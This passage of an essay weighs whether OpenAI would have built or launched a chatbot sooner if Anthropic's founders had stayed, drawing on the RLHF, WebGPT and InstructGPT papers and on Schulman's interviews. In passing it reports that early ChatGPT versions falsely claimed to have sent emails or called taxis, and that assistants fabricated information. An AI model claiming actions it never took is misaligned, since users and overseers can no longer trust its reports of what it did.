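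To compare versions, contractors chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn, producing about 6,000 comparisons. They preferred larger models up to 13 billion parameters but saw little difference between that size and 52 billion, which Askell and colleagues attributed to the contractors' limited training and incentive to finish quickly. The assistant could attempt any task involving text, but it was unreliable. Askell and colleagues admitted that their models "certainly do fabricate information" when used as general assistants.

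Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described applying RLHF to the 52-billion-parameter model. Workers held open-ended conversations with it and picked the more helpful of two replies. In separate conversations they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The team collected about 160,000 of these comparisons and trained the assistant to give helpful replies and avoid harmful ones.

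For about the last five weeks, the team retrained the assistant roughly once a week and gave each new version to the workers. Later comparisons therefore came from better conversations, which produced better models. Workers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues warned that this result might not carry over to real tasks. Workers were not checking facts closely, for instance, and often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

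### OpenAI's two projects

Two lines of work at OpenAI led toward a chatbot, though neither began as one. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. The model typed commands to search, follow links or copy passages, then wrote an answer with references. The team trained it on about 6,000 examples of people doing the same task and about 21,500 comparisons between answers.

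The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model chose one. People preferred that answer to one written by the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the most popular answer on Reddit 69 per cent. But WebGPT answered each question separately, so a user could not ask it to explain its answer or correct a misunderstanding.

Schulman, a co-author, told Patel that this made the next step obvious, because people want to ask follow-up questions and some questions need clarifying before the model can answer them. His team therefore made the next version conversational and built it on GPT-3.5. Lenny Bogdonoff, then at OpenAI, remembers that WebGPT's chat interface became the basis of ChatGPT. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Inside ChatGPT, keeping the lights on while bailing out the hold* (2026), he adds that most people involved did not see its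 significance, because they were also considering alternatives such as an interface for completing code.

OpenAI's other project, InstructGPT, had more support inside the company because customers were already using it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to provide the example answers and rankings, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the same-sized GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

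InstructGPT followed instructions well, but its training involved little conversation. In a sample of the customers' prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used, 45.6 per cent were requests to generate text and only 8.4 per cent were chat. Bai and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT specifically to be harmless, whereas they had trained their own assistant to be.

Some of this work began before the Amodeis' group left. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the company put an early version of InstructGPT into use in January 2021, weeks after it announced Dario's departure. Amanda Askell, lead author of Anthropic's first assistant paper, is also an author of the InstructGPT paper, for work she did at OpenAI. If she and her colleagues had stayed, the research behind the two papers might have been a single project.

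### What each company had by the middle of 2022

By then Anthropic had the better approach to a chatbot, but OpenAI had almost everything else a product needed. Anthropic had chosen open conversation from the start, had trained its assistant to resist harmful requests and could improve it every week. But in the spring its published assistant ran on a fairly small model, and only Anthropic's staff and paid workers had used it. Anthropic had no customers and almost no experience running a public service.

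OpenAI had GPT-3.5, an API with paying customers and a chat assistant that was good at helping with code. Schulman's team had also given the assistant a web browser, but later put less emphasis on it because the model already knew so much. The assistant was not a priority, however. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort went into instruction-following models because it was selling those.

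The departing group could probably have helped most by getting OpenAI to take chat seriously sooner. Schulman came to think that chat was easier to train for than instruction-following. Asking a model to complete a text "in a nice or helpful way" is vague and confuses both the model and the people who label its answers, but most people already have a rough idea of how a helpful robot should talk. Anthropic's researchers were working from that idea in 2021, while chat remained a side project at OpenAI for much of 2022.

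They were also interested in conversation before Anthropic existed. Dario told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss human values with. At OpenAI the group could have used GPT-3 immediately instead of building new models from scratch, so it could plausibly have had a working assistant by the end of 2021. An assistant on GPT-3.5 could have followed in the spring or summer of 2022, perhaps three to nine months before ChatGPT.

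That range may be too generous, because the departing group had help building Anthropic's assistants. The April 2022 paper has 31 authors, but only about a dozen people are known to have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in its first months. Anthropic probably recruited most of the others from elsewhere, and they might not have joined OpenAI if the group had stayed.

OpenAI also coped well without the group. It finished GPT-3.5 about a year after the departures and GPT-4 about seven months after that. The researchers who stayed evidently knew how to train large models, so a dozen more people might have improved the work without speeding it up much. They might even have slowed it down, because Dario did not want to work with Greg Brockman, and fights between leaders over staff and credit would have wasted some of the research department's talent.

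### What Schulman thinks was possible

Schulman has suggested that a chatbot like ChatGPT could have existed years earlier. In an interview after leaving OpenAI, summarised in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he said that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. To show how little is needed, he mentioned nanoGPT, a program written by one person that trains small language models on a single machine.

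The InstructGPT results give this some support. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. GPT-2, which OpenAI had in 2019, was slightly bigger than that small model. A model that size would have known much less than GPT-3.5 and made more mistakes, so Schulman may be exaggerating. But good training can clearly make up for a lot of size when the aim is an assistant that people like using.

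His claim relies heavily on hindsight, though. In 2018 nobody had shown that a model trained to predict text could become a useful assistant, or which kind of human feedback would make it one. Schulman told Patel that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him and that he moved his team to language models only after GPT-3. If OpenAI's main obstacle was not knowing what to build, keeping people who believed early in large models and conversation could have mattered more than one would expect from their number.

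By 2022 OpenAI had that ingredient. It had GPT-3.5 early in the year and a chat assistant for most of it, but did not launch until the end of November. In the meantime, Schulman's team improved the product by combining its chat data with InstructGPT's and teaching the model more about its own limits. Some of that work was quick. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi, and Schulman recalls that about 30 examples were enough to correct this. A company determined to launch in the summer could probably have had a good enough product by then.

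OpenAI was not determined to launch a chatbot, partly because its staff were already used to GPT-4. The launch date therefore depended more on when someone there wanted to release one than on when the technology was ready.

### Building it sooner and releasing it sooner

OpenAI offered InstructGPT to API customers as a trial version for more than a year before making it the standard model in January 2022. OpenAI described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research, the work on making models do what people want, to its product. If the retained team had produced a chatbot in the spring of 2022, OpenAI could have tested it for a similar period and released it later than the real ChatGPT.

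The Amodeis would also have had more control over a chatbot built by their own researchers than over Schulman's. If Askell, Kaplan and others had built OpenAI's assistant under Dario, he could have called it a research tool, restricted access to it and decided when to show it to the rest of the company. In their first assistant paper, the group described the chatbot as a "laboratory" for studying alignment. The same people later kept Claude private at Anthropic, so they could well have built OpenAI's chatbot sooner but released it later.

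But a finished chatbot is harder to hold back than an unfinished one. Other employees would have used it, and some would have wanted to sell it, as happened with GPT-3. A good assistant in early 2022 would have given Altman many months to change his mind, instead of a few weeks at the end of the year. If he had seen it attract the kind of enthusiasm ChatGPT later did, he might have launched it that summer. This is the most plausible way keeping the Amodeis could have led to an earlier launch.

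The team might instead have sped up GPT-4, which was closer to Dario's interests than a chat page for an older model. OpenAI took about 20 months to finish training GPT-4 after the team left. If the team had stayed and cut that time by 15 per cent, training would have ended about three months sooner, in May 2022. With the same seven months of testing, OpenAI could have released GPT-4 in the middle of December. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4 to launch its first chatbot, the launch would then have come only about two weeks later than ChatGPT's did, compared with three and a half months later on GPT-4's real schedule.

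People who had led the work on GPT-3 might have achieved a 15 per cent improvement, but there is no direct evidence that they would have. Large training runs also have to wait for chips, and more researchers would not make the chips arrive sooner. And the Amodeis might have spent any time they saved on more testing. Finishing GPT-4 early would probably have made their colleagues lose interest in a GPT-3.5 chatbot even sooner, making a separate summer launch less likely.

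### Two groups instead of one

The split may itself have sped up chatbot development, because it put two capable teams to work on much the same problem with different methods. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to imitate good answers before it began reinforcement learning, while Anthropic skipped that stage and relied on comparisons and frequent retraining. If the teams had stayed together, a single leader might have chosen one method and given the other no staff or computing power.

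Each team could also read what the other published. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI took their description of a good model, "helpful, honest, and harmless", from Anthropic's December 2021 paper. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic discussed InstructGPT and WebGPT in their paper, and tested their assistant on prompts that OpenAI had published with InstructGPT. OpenAI therefore still got some of the benefit of the departed group's research, so keeping the group would have made less difference than the number of researchers lost would suggest.

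Without the split, some of Anthropic's investors might also have put nothing into language models, and some of its new recruits might have worked on something else. OpenAI would have been stronger, but there would perhaps have been less research on chatbots overall.

However, none of the 2021 and 2022 papers shows either company hurrying because of the other. Both published their methods in some detail, which would be odd in a close race. OpenAI reportedly came under pressure to release its chatbot first only in November 2022, after both companies had working ones. Rivalry may therefore have contributed more to ChatGPT's release than to its development. If the group had stayed, OpenAI could have had its chatbot by the summer, with nobody outside the company pushing for a quick release.
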